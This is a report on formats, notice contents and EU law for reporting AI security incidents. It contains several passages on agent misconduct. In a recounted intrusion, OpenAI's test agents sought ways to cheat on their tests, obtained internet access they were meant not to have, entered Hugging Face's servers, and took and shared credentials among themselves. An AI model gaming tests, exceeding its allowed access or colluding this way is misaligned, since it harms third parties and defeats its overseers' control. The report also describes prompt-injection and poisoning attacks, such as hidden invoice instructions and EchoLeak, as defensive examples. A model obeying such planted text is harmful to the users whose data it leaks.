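An aircraft type may fly for decades, so a lesson about its controls stays useful for a long time. But developers replace AI models within months, so a detailed explanation of one model's behaviour may be out of date by the time other companies read it. Lessons about stolen credentials and badly isolated test environments should last longer, because companies can repeat those mistakes whichever model they use.

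## Which standard report formats exist, and how do they differ?

Several organisations have written standard formats for reporting AI incidents, but none has become the norm. Some formats mainly record who was harmed and how badly, while others mainly record how an attacker got in. Reports of one kind are hard to convert into the other.

The OECD's framework, by Perset and colleagues, records harm. In *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, Garris presented a draft international standard based on this framework at NIST's workshop in May 2026. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) proposed a similar list for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The European Commission has drafted a template for companies that must report under the EU AI Act.

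For AI security incidents, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues developed a taxonomy in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) and have since revised it. MITRE runs an exchange with its own form. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to handle both kinds of report.

| Format | Main purpose | Size | Near misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Helping policymakers compare incidents across countries | 29 fields, 7 required | Accepted as "hazards" | Published in 2025 |
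| ISO/IEC 25870 | Giving any organisation a minimum set of fields | 36 fields in May 2026 | Count as incidents | Working draft |
| CSET components | Designing compulsory reporting schemes | 9 components | Reporting would be compulsory | Proposal from 2025 |
| Commission template for high-risk systems | Informing market regulators | 5 sections | No category for them | Draft from 2025 |
| Bieringer taxonomy | Describing attacks and finding affected parties | 3 parts on the vulnerability, 4 on the incident | No incident without harm, but the vulnerability can have its own record | Basis of a 2026 specification |
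| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Informing defenders about real attacks | 53 fields, 15 required | Can fit if the event broke a policy | Open since 2024 |
| FLARE-AI | Sending one report to several recipients | 17–30 fields, 6 required | Accepted, usually as vulnerabilities or hazards | Working demo |

The sizes are not directly comparable, because each of CSET's components is a heading that covers several items.

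### Formats that record harm

Perset and colleagues began with 88 possible fields from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, an international portal for product recalls, and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents in the news. They kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 others. None of the sources was designed mainly for security teams, which helps explain why the framework has long lists of industries and affected groups but no dedicated field for an attacker's method. The closest field is a short-answer box about wrongful use of the system.

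The seven required fields are the title, description, AI system's role, submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The system's name, its version and the date are optional. Making the name and version optional suits a form that anybody can fill in, since a person harmed by an AI system may not know which model it used. But it makes the reports less useful for warning other users of the same model. Authorities that adopt the framework can make more fields required.

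In spring 2025, the OECD asked the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body IEC to turn the framework into a standard. According to Garris, who edits the draft, the standard has five categories: administrative information, the incident, the AI system, analysis of the incident, and everything else. The incident category, which describes the harm, is the largest. The drafters want the standard to stay compatible with the OECD framework.

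In May 2026, the target date for the standard was 19 October 2027. In June, ISO still listed the project at the working-draft stage, with three more rounds of drafts to come before publication.

The standard would settle only the fields, and not which incidents to report, who should report them or who should receive the reports.

Dixon and Frase would require companies to report near misses, which the OECD treats as hazards, because these resemble incidents in everything except the outcome and can show what prevented the harm. Reporting would generally stay voluntary for unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event. The report components they propose include seven measures of severity, such as how long the harm lasted and whether it can be repaired. An attack would go under "mechanism of harm", which separates technical causes from human ones such as deliberate abuse.

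The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) looks like a form for reporting faulty products. It has fields for a serial number, a batch number and a firmware version, but none for an attacker, a stolen credential or an indicator of compromise. A company could put those details in the general description.

The template handles dates better than the OECD framework, which has only the date of the first known occurrence. A company enters when the incident began and ended, when it detected the incident, and when it realised it had to report it. A regulator could use those dates to see whether a company was slow to notice an incident or slow to report it.

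The Commission has also published a template for the most capable general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law determines which companies must use the templates and when.

### Formats that record an attack

Security formats grew out of catalogues of software flaws. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists three things that people now expect in a complete CVE entry: a standard name for the affected product, a standard label for the type of weakness, and a severity score. The product name lets a company quickly check whether it uses the faulty software. None of the three identifies a victim. CVE began in 1999, but these elements became formal parts of the system only in the mid-2000s, so it is not surprising that AI has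 no agreed equivalents yet.

Bieringer and colleagues asked twelve specialists in fields such as security, AI testing and market oversight what they wanted from a report, then developed a taxonomy with separate records for vulnerabilities and incidents. The vulnerability record describes the model, its exact version, its intended use, the attack the weakness allows and the asset at risk. It also includes where in the supply chain the weakness arose, so that somebody can notify the other organisations that have it. The incident record describes what happened and what followed.

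A vulnerability record can link to several incident records, and an incident record can link to several vulnerability records. If attackers use one weakness against 40 companies, one vulnerability record is linked to 40 incident records. An attack that combines two weaknesses produces one incident record linked to two vulnerability records.

This taxonomy is the scientific basis for a specification from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (March 2026) sets out a global framework for what it calls the AI Common Incident Expression. A second part, published the same month, covers a common container for the reports. This format, which has its roots in security, is therefore already published, while the ISO standard is still in preparation.

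MITRE's exchange grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Companies that use the catalogue's names can tell when they have seen the same technique. According to SecurityWeek, the exchange structures its data in STIX, an existing format for sharing information about cyber threats, so security teams may be able to use tools they already have.

IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) reports that MITRE removes identifying details from the incidents it shares and limited the number of required fields to make reporting easier. Still, Longpre and colleagues counted 15 required fields on MITRE's form, the second-highest number among the 12 systems they compared, after CISA's 18 to 20.

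MITRE keeps developing the catalogue. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new ways to submit material, monthly updates and a first "rapid response" report on an emerging incident.

### One incident in two formats

Suppose an attacker emails an invoice to a payroll company. Hidden text in the invoice instructs the company's AI agent to send a file to an outside address, and the agent does so. The file contains the bank details of 300 workers and an access token for the company's document store. Two days later, somebody diverts €30,000 in wages from 12 of the workers.

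| Subject | OECD framework | Bieringer taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | AI system was a contributing factor; intentional misuse | Hidden instructions in a document took over the agent |
| The AI system | Name and version, both optional | Type of model, exact version, intended use |
| What the attacker was after | No dedicated field | Payroll file and access token |
| Harm | Economic; €30,000; 300 workers affected | Covered in the section on implications |
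| Severity | "Incident" or "serious incident" | No score yet |
| Setting | Country, industry, business function | How the company used the model and protected it |
| Related cases | No dedicated field | Link to the vulnerability, and through it to other incidents |

Each record is useful to different people. A labour ministry could combine the OECD record with others to see how often AI incidents cost workers money. Another payroll company could use the security record to check whether its own agent follows instructions hidden in invoices.

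### What translation loses

A full account of the payroll incident would fit in the OECD's description box, but software can't easily sort or compare free text. Somebody would have to read through the descriptions to find every case in which a hidden instruction took over an agent. Bieringer and colleagues found that people who labelled the same incidents mostly agreed on the topics, but that ChatGPT was of limited use for labelling them. Newer models may well do better, but they can't recover details the reporter left out, such as a version number.

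Translating a security record into a harm record is difficult for a different reason, because nobody can work out the harm from the technique. The same hidden instruction could cost one company nothing and another €30,000. The security team may not know about the diverted wages, which the workers and their banks would notice first. Whoever fills in the OECD form would have to guess the type of harm or wait until it is known.

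"Severity" means different things in OECD and CVE reports, which causes trouble when converting in either direction. The OECD's scale, which runs from "hazard" to "disaster", rates the consequences of an event. A CVE severity score rates a weakness, whether or not anybody has exploited it. A program that copied CVE scores into the OECD field could label a dangerous flaw a disaster even if it had harmed nobody.

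*When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that the framework's lack of cybersecurity information could stop security professionals from adopting it. The post separates accidents from incidents that an attacker causes. In one accident it describes, a British traffic camera mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, and someone else was fined. Since no attacker was involved, a security format would have little to record about that case.

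The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't fit this division, because OpenAI's agents behaved like intruders but no attacker had sent them. A harm form would miss most of the intrusion, while a security form might have an attacker field that nobody could fill in. Bieringer and colleagues are now adapting their taxonomy to agents with advice from another 20 experts.

Sidhu and colleagues give a reason not to merge the formats into a single large form. They argue that conflicting definitions of an incident cause problems, because legal duties depend on them, but that several classification schemes can usefully coexist because they answer different questions. The AI Incident Database already hosts several. The drawback is that somebody has to classify the incidents, and nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

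Keeping two linked records therefore seems better than converting one into the other. Garris describes the ISO draft as a complement to CVE and ATLAS that would add details about the AI system and the harm. If the payroll company gave both of its records the same incident number, the ministry and the second payroll company could each find the details they needed.

### How FLARE-AI works

A person reporting to FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions:

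1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could somebody with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the system stops the normal submission and directs the person to specialised authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the first two answers determine the type of report:

| | Malicious use possible | Malicious use not a concern |
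|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The type determines which fields appear next. For example, someone reporting a hazard doesn't see questions about an attacker's aims and resources. Selecting an AI product also brings up the usage policies that the flaw may violate, and choosing a broad category of harm opens a list of narrower ones. Only six fields are required: an identifier for the reporter, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional.

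The first question can cause near misses to be misclassified. If an agent enters a stranger's server and leaves without doing damage, a reporter could reasonably answer that no harm has occurred. The system would then file the break-in as a vulnerability, alongside weaknesses that nobody has exploited. Asking separately whether the event happened would fix this.

FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other programs can read. The file uses JSON, a common text format that pairs labels with values, or JSON-LD, a version that also links the labels to shared definitions. A shortened record of the payroll incident, without the links to those definitions, could look like this:

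```json
{
  "@type": "flare:AIFlawReport",
  "schema:name": "Hidden invoice text makes agent email payroll file",
  "schema:dateCreated": "2026-03-06T09:30:00",
  "flare:aiSystem": [
    { "name": "ExampleAgent", "version": "4.1" }
  ],
  "flare:reportType": ["Malicious Use", "Real-World Incidents"],
  "flare:severity": "high",
  "flare:specificHarmTypes": ["Financial loss"],
  "flare:classification": {
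    "flare:realWorldHarm": true,
    "flare:maliciousUse": true,
    "flare:csamInvolved": false
  },
  "flare:evidence": {
    "flare:stepsToReproduce": "Give the agent the attached invoice to process."
  }
}
```

This record describes the harm and how to reproduce the attack. FLARE-AI can use the system's name to suggest recipients: the developer, suitable security coordinators and incident databases. The reporter chooses who should get the report and sends it to all of them at once, by email or directly into their software. Versions can differ by recipient, so a developer can receive the full technical details while a public database gets only what is safe to publish.

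The system can also convert reports for recipients such as CVE and the CERT coordination centre, which use other formats. This works best when the FLARE-AI report is more detailed than the converted one, because conversion can drop or rename fields but can't add missing facts.

FLARE-AI lets reporters create and download a report without storing it on FLARE-AI's servers or sending it to anyone. This protects confidential information and avoids creating a central store of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want to steal. Longpre and colleagues describe the system as a tool for coordination. It doesn't produce the forms regulators require, so a European company would still have to fill in the Commission's template separately.

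### How many fields?

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations while designing FLARE-AI, and found a persistent disagreement between recipients of reports, who wanted more information, and senders, who wanted shorter forms.

Developers asked for the reporter's country, because their legal duties vary by place, and for a link to the session in which the problem occurred. Recipients of reports also said they urgently need to know whether a flaw is public or soon will be, but only the forms from Google and the CERT coordination centre include this.

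Security researchers who report flaws worried that too many required fields would discourage people from reporting. Academic researchers pointed out that people filing reports can't always know the answers. For example, an outsider usually can't know whether a model misbehaved because of its training data or its standing instructions, so a required "cause" field would encourage guessing. FLARE-AI's designers responded by adding "unknown" as an answer to some questions.

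The number of fields is a crude measure of both burden and usefulness. Longpre and colleagues also counted how many kinds of information each form covers, and some shorter forms cover more than longer ones. One of OpenAI's forms covers 11 kinds with seven fields, while the AI Incident Database's form covers nine with 19. The OECD's form covers 21 kinds with 29 fields, and MITRE's covers 19 with 53. FLARE-AI covers the most kinds, 22, but its designers also drew up the list of kinds.

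Nobody has shown how many reports a long form deters. Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on flaws they had already found, which helped the designers fix confusing wording. The designers have not yet measured whether the system brings in more reports or speeds up repairs.

The case for short forms is strongest for volunteers, who get little in return for their time and can give up. It is much weaker for a company reporting its own incident. The payroll company knows which agent it runs and has the logs, so it could reasonably answer 30 questions, though not all of them on the first day.

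### Reporting in stages

The Commission's template lets a company send the facts it has now and add the rest later. The company marks each report as initial, follow-up or final and, unless the report is final, gives the expected date of the next one. Initial and follow-up reports contain preliminary findings and planned investigations, while the final report contains the likely causes.

In its first report, the payroll company could state that its agent had sent a payroll file to an outside address, that the company had cancelled the token, and that it did not yet know why the agent had sent the file. A week later, the company could add the hidden text in the invoice and the diverted wages in a follow-up report. In the final report, it could explain why the agent had permission to email the file and what the company had changed.

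The Commission's template also has an option for a final report concluding that the incident was not reportable. It includes a statement that submitting the form is not a conclusion that the AI system failed. Both features make it less risky to report early, when a company may not know whether an event will meet the legal threshold.

Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency to find facts that are not apparent at first, so that completing a report does not depend entirely on the company. The agency would be most useful when a company has stopped investigating because it has fixed its own problem, while other users of the same model still need to know the cause.

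Staged reports create more work. The payroll company would write three documents instead of one, and each recipient would have to match the later versions to the first. A permanent incident number and a short list of changes would make this easier. The list matters most when an early report was wrong, as Salesloft's first notice about Drift was, because recipients who have already acted on that report need to see the correction without rereading the whole form.

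## What would a downstream platform need to find in a notice?

When a notice arrives, a downstream platform has to work out whether the incident affects it, what to shut off or replace, what to check, whom to tell, and when it will learn more. A good notice contains the facts needed to answer those questions and little else, so it can leave out most of what an investigator would want.

In a hypothetical case, an online shop uses a customer-service agent that a supplier runs on its own servers. The agent can read the shop's orders and issue refunds, and it holds an access token for the shop's order system. The supplier then discovers that somebody has broken into its servers.

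### Five decisions and the facts they need

| The shop must decide | Fields | What the supplier might write |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the incident affects it | Systems and versions; time window | "Refund feature, EU servers, 4 to 9 March (UTC)" |
| What to shut off or replace | Data and credentials touched; action requested | "Cancel the agent's order-system token now. Only you can do this." |
| What to check | Indicators of compromise | "Look for refunds to the account below" |
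| Whom to tell | Kinds of personal data; permission to forward | "Names and addresses of customers who wrote to the agent. You may forward this notice." |
| When it will know more | Contact; date of next update | "Thursday 17:00 UTC, even if nothing has changed" |

The supplier also needs to say how confident it is in each claim, because the shop will respond differently to a confirmed theft than to a suspected one.

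The supplier should describe the affected system by the features involved, because the shop knows which features it has switched on. The shop may not know which version of the agent it uses, since the supplier can update the agent without asking. For software that recipients install themselves, the exact version number is more useful.

The time window should start early enough to allow for timing errors. An agent's records may come from several machines, and Pustozerova and colleagues note that such machines can have inconsistent clocks and delays. If the supplier is sure only that the intruder was active on 5 March, it can ask the shop to check from 4 March or earlier. The shop would have a little more to search, but a window that starts too late could make it miss the break-in.

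Some attackers change an AI model instead of stealing anything. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) explains that someone may have poisoned the training data weeks or months before anybody notices odd behaviour, and that the model may have made flawed decisions about thousands of people without exposing a single record. A field for stolen data would then be empty. The shop would need to know when the agent's decisions became unreliable, whether to review the refunds made since then, and which earlier version the supplier still trusts.

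For each credential, the supplier should state what it gives access to, whether the intruder took it or merely could have, and who can cancel it. In the Drift thefts of 2025, Salesloft could cut some connections for its customers, but others stayed open until the customers cancelled their own keys.

The entry for data should include where any copies are now. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent in the Hugging Face intrusion took rows from a private dataset and put them in a public one. The owner of the private dataset would want to know that strangers could have read the rows, and for how long.

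Indicators of compromise are useful only if the recipient can search for them. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what a log records and what it means. For example, a log may show that an agent clicked on a certain part of a web page, but not that it pressed "approve". The supplier should translate the log entry and tell the shop that the agent approved refund 4481 at 14:02, so that the shop can find the payment.

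"We have found no evidence of misuse" could mean that the supplier has searched complete logs or that it has hardly started. The supplier could make this clear by stating what it has and hasn't checked: "We have checked all refunds since 4 March. We have not yet checked address changes."

The shop may also need to warn its payment company or its own customers, and a notice marked "confidential" could make it hesitate. Security teams already have a set of sharing labels called the Traffic Light Protocol. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) is labeled TLP:CLEAR, which means that anyone may pass it on. A supplier can use a more restrictive label for the indicators and leave the request to cancel tokens unrestricted.

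The contact should be able to answer questions about the incident outside office hours. The shop also needs a way to check that the notice is genuine, because a criminal could send a fake one with a link for "replacing" the token. Posting the same incident number in the supplier's customer portal would let the shop check this easily.

### What an agent adds

The fields listed so far would work for a break-in at almost any software company. Notices about incidents involving AI agents need extra fields because agents choose their own steps, use other programs and pass work to one another.

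Pustozerova and colleagues used input from 23 experts to compile a list of 17 elements that a report on a compromised agent could include. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) had earlier proposed three broad categories: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of and access to the system, and information about its tools. Both proposals are mainly meant to help people find the cause of an incident. The shop needs only a small part of this information, as the table shows.

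| Information | What the shop can do with it | What the supplier keeps | What the supplier sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended and actual autonomy | Decide which actions a person must approve from now on | Settings and approval records | Which actions went ahead without approval, and whether they should have |
| Tools available and used | Decide which connected systems to search first | Every call to a tool, with the inputs and results | The shop's systems that the agent used, and others it could have used |
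| Changes to memory | Find out whether bad instructions remain | Copies of the memory before and after each change | Date of the last clean copy, and whether the supplier has restored it |
| Identity | Search the right account's logs | The account and token behind every action | The account names, and a safe way to recognise the token |
| Delegation | Cut off the source of the instructions | The full chain from the first request to the final action | Who or what started the action |
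| Communication between agents | Find other agents that received bad instructions or stolen keys | All messages between agents | Which of the shop's agents received them |

Intended autonomy is what the agent's design allows it to do alone, and actual autonomy is what it did alone during the incident. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a range. At one end, an agent writes code that exposes private data, but a person approves it. At the other, an agent runs continuously and executes insecure code that nobody has looked at. If the shop's staff approved every fraudulent refund, the shop needs to fix its approval process. If the agent was meant to ask for approval and did not, the shop should switch off refunds until the supplier knows why.

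Distinguishing the tools an agent used from those it only had available saves the platform work. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this to phone apps, which often request more permissions than they use. If the agent could also edit the shop's product pages, but the supplier's complete logs show that it never did, the shop can check the refunds first. If the logs have gaps, the supplier should say so, and the shop should treat every available tool as a possible target.

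Memory matters because an intruder's instructions can remain there after the intruder loses access. For example, an intruder could add a note to the agent's memory that refunds to a certain account need no further checks. Cancelling stolen tokens would lock the intruder out, but the agent would still follow the note. To detect such tampering, Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to record what an agent reads from and writes to its memory.

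A downstream platform would need to know whose account the agent used, since an agent may act with a user's permissions or have its own account. If it used the shop manager's account, the order system will show the manager's name beside every fraudulent refund, and the shop could waste a day investigating the manager. The platform would also need the delegation chain, which shows which agents passed on the request. A refund agent may have worked correctly while following a request from another agent that an attacker had tricked, and shutting down only the refund agent would then leave the tricked agent running.

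The Hugging Face intrusion shows why communication between agents needs its own field in a notice. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI meant to isolate its agents fully from one another, but many looked for a way to cheat on their tests through the company's package store and so noticed other agents running in parallel. OpenAI says that on 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the agents' message board, where agents in later tests could pick them up. Hugging Face could see what an agent did on its servers, but only OpenAI had the whole message board. An operator that finds a stolen key in one agent's records therefore has to search the other agents' messages too, and tell the key's owner that more than one agent may have it.

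These recommendations come from expert judgement, and nobody has tested whether recipients respond faster or better with this information. Pustozerova and colleagues call their scheme preliminary and leave open which elements should be compulsory. They designed it for agents that come under attack, although they think it could also describe agents that cause incidents.

An agent's written reasoning is the clearest example of information that investigators need more than victims do, since the shop can cancel a token without reading it. Ezell and colleagues consider the reasoning relevant to every type of cause in their framework, but they warn that it does not always match how the model reached its decision.

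### Evidence to keep

Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact model and system version, basic details of the tools, and logs with the sensitive parts removed. Developers would keep the complete inputs and outputs, a history of changes to the system, and a record of each tool's condition before, during and after the agent used it, so that investigators could ask for these later.

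Ezell and colleagues show the difference with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public advisories described what could happen, but investigators would need detailed logs, the model's reasoning and the history of Copilot's defences to work out exactly why it followed the hidden instructions and whether the fix was enough.

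A Copilot customer couldn't do much with those logs on the first day. But the customer would reasonably want to know whether anyone had examined the logs, and what they had concluded, before trusting the assistant with sensitive mail again. The final report should include that conclusion, even if Microsoft never shares the logs themselves.

Cleaning up after an incident can easily destroy evidence. The credentials that connected the two companies' investigations in July were in files that OpenAI had preserved while arranging to have them removed from an outside storage account. Hugging Face had also saved logs as evidence while still fighting the intruder, and the technical summary that Schneier reproduces relies on them.

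Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to an openly available model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Companies can easily overlook that sending raw evidence to an outside AI service is itself a kind of disclosure.

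Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the agent under investigation may be able to alter its own records, so the operator should store them where the agent can't reach them. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a working draft from an internet standards body, proposes a common format for digitally signed records of agents' messages, tool calls and reasoning. A signature can show that a record was changed after signing, but not that it was complete or accurate when signed.

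Companies also have to decide how long to keep everything. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. They recommend that companies likewise set a standard period, which they can extend when they need to investigate. This works only if the company notices the problem before the records are deleted. Pustozerova and colleagues say that even the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for certain logs may be too short when an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually.

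A first notice should ask recipients to save their own logs as well as change their passwords. They can't assume that the supplier will show them the records it has kept. Legal 500 notes that contracts with AI vendors may not mention cooperation with forensic investigations. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that SAFE, an incident exchange proposed by a coalition of more than 120 organisations, would require participants to preserve detailed records. That requirement alone would not settle who may see the records.

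### What to send at each stage

The first notice should go out as soon as recipients can act on it, which is often well before anyone knows the cause. The supplier could write to the shop once it has good reason to think somebody took the token. It would name the affected feature, give a provisional time window, ask the shop to cancel the token and save its logs, and promise another message by a set time. It can write "not known" in any other field.

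Deadlines for a first message vary widely. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* give US federal agencies one hour to notify CISA. Under the SAFE proposal, companies would be expected to notify customers within 72 hours of a "credible" exposure and publish a preliminary report within 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

One hour may be reasonable for a message to a central agency that has staff to sort through alerts. If every supplier wrote to every customer that quickly, the shop would receive many false alarms and might start ignoring them. But 72 hours is a long time to leave a stolen token working. The supplier can avoid some of this problem by first sending the urgent request to customers whose tokens the intruder could have reached, then sending a wider notice once it has checked the rest.

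An update should include what has changed and what the recipient should do differently. For example, Hugging Face reported in its later technical summary that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the cybersecurity tests they were trying to solve, and that the only customer records they had read were technical data about search queries. This gave nearly all of its customers a reason to stop looking for stolen files. The owners of the five datasets needed a different message, addressed to them and naming the dataset.

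The final report should give the cause, the confirmed dates, the full list of affected systems, what the sender has fixed, and anything the investigation could not settle. The shop will use it to decide whether to reconnect the agent and with which permissions. If the supplier still doesn't know how the intruder got in, the shop needs to know that before it issues a new token.

The supplier can send agent-specific details in stages too. It should know quickly which of the shop's systems its agent was connected to, and can list them in the first notice. It may need days to establish which of those systems the agent used and whether somebody changed the agent's memory. Explaining why the agent followed a malicious instruction may take weeks, and may not be possible.

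### Hugging Face's notice, field by field

Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July 2026, three days after removing the intruder. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the notice "the victim's view", because only OpenAI could later say whose agents were involved. The table separates what Hugging Face could not yet have known from what it probably knew but left out.

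| Field | What Hugging Face gave | What it could not yet know | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Its dataset-processing system and several internal clusters of servers | | |
| Time window | An intrusion "over a weekend", detected "earlier this week" | | Dates |
| Data | A limited set of internal datasets | Whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data | The kinds of internal data |
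| Credentials | Several that its own services used, which it had replaced | | What kinds they were |
| Indicators of compromise | The fact that it had extracted some | | The indicators |
| Action requested | Replace any access tokens and review recent account activity | | How far back to look, and for what |
| Confidence | Different wording for verified, provisional and unfinished findings | | |
| Intruder | An autonomous system of agents, running thousands of actions | The model and its operator | |
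| Contact | A security email address | | |
| Next update | A promise to contact affected parties directly | | A date |

Hugging Face was careful to say how sure it was of each finding. It had "verified" that its software packages were clean. For public models, datasets and hosted apps, it wrote only that it had found no evidence of tampering, and it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data. A platform that installed Hugging Face's packages could therefore be more confident about them than about private data it had stored there. The later summary supported the earlier assessment, since Hugging Face had found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets, apps or packages.

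The missing dates are harder to defend. Hugging Face had already reconstructed a timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events, so it probably had at least approximate dates. A reader could guess that the weekend was 11–12 July, but Fortune reported on 24 July that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. Customers who had been told to review "recent activity" therefore didn't know how far back to look.

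Hugging Face may have had good reasons to withhold the indicators from the public, such as the risk of exposing another victim, but it could still have explained how customers could request them. It might also have been unable to tell, after three days, whether the intruder had any users' tokens. Saying so would have helped users judge how urgently to replace theirs.

The notice also left its advice to users until late, giving it two sentences after sections on the attack and the company's response. Nearly half of the text was about how Hugging Face had analysed the attack and what other defenders could learn from it. In the comments, one reader asked whether there was a feed for future security incidents. A company that depends on Hugging Face shouldn't have to come across a blog post by chance to find out that it should replace its tokens.

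### The same notice as a short record

The record below contains the information a customer would have needed on 16 July but does not describe how the attack worked. It uses YAML, a text format that people and programs can read. "Added" marks information missing from Hugging Face's notice. The intrusion dates come from later accounts, and the other additions are invented.

```yaml
incident: HF-2026-07              # added
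stage: first notice
issued: 2026-07-16
sharing: anyone may forward this  # added

do_now:
  - Replace your Hugging Face access tokens.
  - Review account activity since 2026-07-06.  # date added
  - Save your own logs from that date.         # added

time_window:
  first_known_entry: 2026-07-11   # added; provisional
  last_known_action: 2026-07-13   # added; provisional

systems:
  affected: dataset processing; several internal clusters
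  packages_and_container_images: verified clean
  public_models_datasets_apps: no evidence of tampering

data:
  internal_datasets: limited set accessed; confirmed
  customer_and_partner_data: still checking

credentials:
  hugging_face_services: several accessed; replaced
  user_tokens: not yet known      # added

intruder:
  type: autonomous agent system; confirmed
  model: not known
  operator: not known             # added

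indicators: available to customers on request  # added
contact: Hugging Face security team, by email
next_update: 2026-07-20, even if nothing has changed  # added
```

The start date for reviewing accounts is five days before the first known entry. This margin would have mattered to the 14 users whose credentials an agent found on Friday 10 July. The agent confirmed that their accounts could write to Hugging Face's platform, then posted the credentials on the message board. A user who checked only the weekend's activity would have missed this. The margin is useful because Hugging Face may not have known about these credentials on 16 July.

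This record leaves out the weakness that let the intruder in. People who run similar dataset-processing systems might consider that the most important thing to include, because they need it to protect their own systems. But they need it whether or not they are Hugging Face customers, and most customers can't use it. Hugging Face could send it separately as a vulnerability report and link to the report from the notice.

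On 21 July, OpenAI could have filled in the section on the intruder and added the fields that only an operator can complete. For example, it could have reported that the agents were meant to have no direct internet access but had obtained it, that they had shared Hugging Face credentials with one another, and that it was still checking which other outside accounts they had used. If OpenAI had used the incident number from Hugging Face's original notice, a customer's software could have attached these facts to that notice automatically. The customer would then have known that copies of some credentials remained in the agents' files, so replacing a token was still worthwhile even after Hugging Face had removed the intruder.

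## What does the law require, and whom does it leave uninformed?

Several laws require companies to report some AI security incidents, but the reports usually go to a regulator. Hardly any law requires a company to warn a third party whose systems its AI agent has entered. None of the laws in force in July 2026 would have got the news to Hugging Face sooner, mainly because OpenAI did not connect its agents with the intrusion until 20 July.

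### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk". Four other EU laws on cybersecurity or personal data apply whether or not an incident involves AI.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline for first report | Recipient | Who else the company must tell | Status in December 2026 |
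|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National market regulator or the EU's AI Office | Nobody | Little practical effect until December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Nobody | In force |
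| Cyber Resilience Act (software and connected devices) | Attackers exploit a flaw in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | 24 hours | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Affected users | Reporting began on 11 September 2026 |
| NIS2 (essential services and digital infrastructure) | Significant incident affecting the service | 24 hours | National response team or authority | Customers, where appropriate | In force through national laws |
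| DORA (banks and other financial firms) | Major computer incident | 4 hours after the firm classes it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | Financial regulator | Clients whose financial interests it affects | In force |
| GDPR (personal data) | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority | People at high risk | In force |

The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" turns on harm. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, the incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

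- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company has two days to report the disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other cases. The Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) aims to align this reporting with the OECD's framework, which, like the Act, records harm.

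Sources disagree about whether Article 73 of the Act already applies. Pustozerova and colleagues write that it has applied since 2 August 2026. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give two later dates: 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

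The wording of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), supports the earlier date. The law postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. But the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, Article 73 covers almost no systems, so the central bank's dates better indicate what companies will have to do.

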